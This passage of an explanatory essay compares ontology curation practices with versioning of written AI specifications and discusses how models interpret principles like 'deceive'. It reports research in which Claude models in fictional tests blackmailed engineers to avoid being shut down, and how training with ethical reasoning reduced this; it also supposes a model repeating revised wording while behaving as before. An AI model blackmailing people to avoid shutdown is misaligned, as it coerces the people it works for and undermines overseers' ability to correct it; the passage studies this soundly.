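Developers rarely give current AI systems a goal as a formula over features. They write it in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should behave and why, and OpenAI's Model Spec does a similar job for its models. Both companies revise these texts and publish the new versions, so some of the curators' practices already have a counterpart:

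| Practice in an ontology | Counterpart for a written specification |
|---|---|
| Dated releases | Published versions of the text |
| A record of edits | Changes to the wording, which anyone can find by comparing versions |
| Reasons for a rule or term | Explanations in the text, especially in Anthropic's constitution |
| Checking old records after a revision | Running the same tests on each new model, which covers behaviour only |
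| A new identifier for a new meaning | None for the model's concepts |
| Links from old terms to new ones | None for the model's concepts |

The missing practices matter because each new model interprets a specification using its own concepts. Suppose a specification forbids deceiving the user. One model's concept of deception might cover only false statements, while its successor's also covers misleading silence. The rule would then have changed in effect, although comparing the two texts would show no difference. The meaning of Cimino's "hepatitis, not elsewhere classified" also changed without anybody editing the term, but a curator could at least see which new terms had narrowed it.

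Conversely, the company might rewrite the rule to include misleading silence, and the next model might learn to repeat the new wording while behaving as before. Numbering the clauses wouldn't help in either case, because a number would identify the sentence, not the model's interpretation of it.

Developers therefore have to find out from behaviour how a model has understood a principle. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which earlier training had not carried over. In fictional scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's companion post of the same title. One reason, according to the newsletter *How Anthropic aligns its models*, was that the usual safety training consisted of conversations and didn't cover situations in which the model used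 tools and acted on its own.

Training the model on good behaviour in similar scenarios improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. As in CoinRun, the training examples didn't separate the principle from the setting.

Adding reasons to the examples worked better than training on examples alone. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* summarises a comparison in which the rate of blackmail started at 22%. Training on good responses reduced it to 15%, and training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model was an adviser in this training, not the one under threat. According to Clauday, 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios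 like the test. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

These results fit curators' experience that an old definition is easier to apply to a new case if somebody recorded what it was for. They don't show that the models now have the concepts their developers intended. The experiments used older Claude models, and a model could score zero on one kind of dilemma with any of many different ideas of what was wrong with blackmail. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, so the test can no longer distinguish between them.

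In these experiments, the advice carried over to a very different situation, but the training on similar scenarios hardly did. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will apply a principle outside the setting where it learned it.

A developer could combine evidence from behaviour with evidence from features. For each important word in the specification, such as "deceive", every new model could classify the same set of situations, much as the heart-attack agent could rescore its stored cases. A crosscoder could then show whether the features active in those situations have close matches in the previous model. If both the classifications and the features had changed, somebody should reread the rule that uses the word before the new model is deployed. If neither had changed, the developer would know only that the models agree about those situations.
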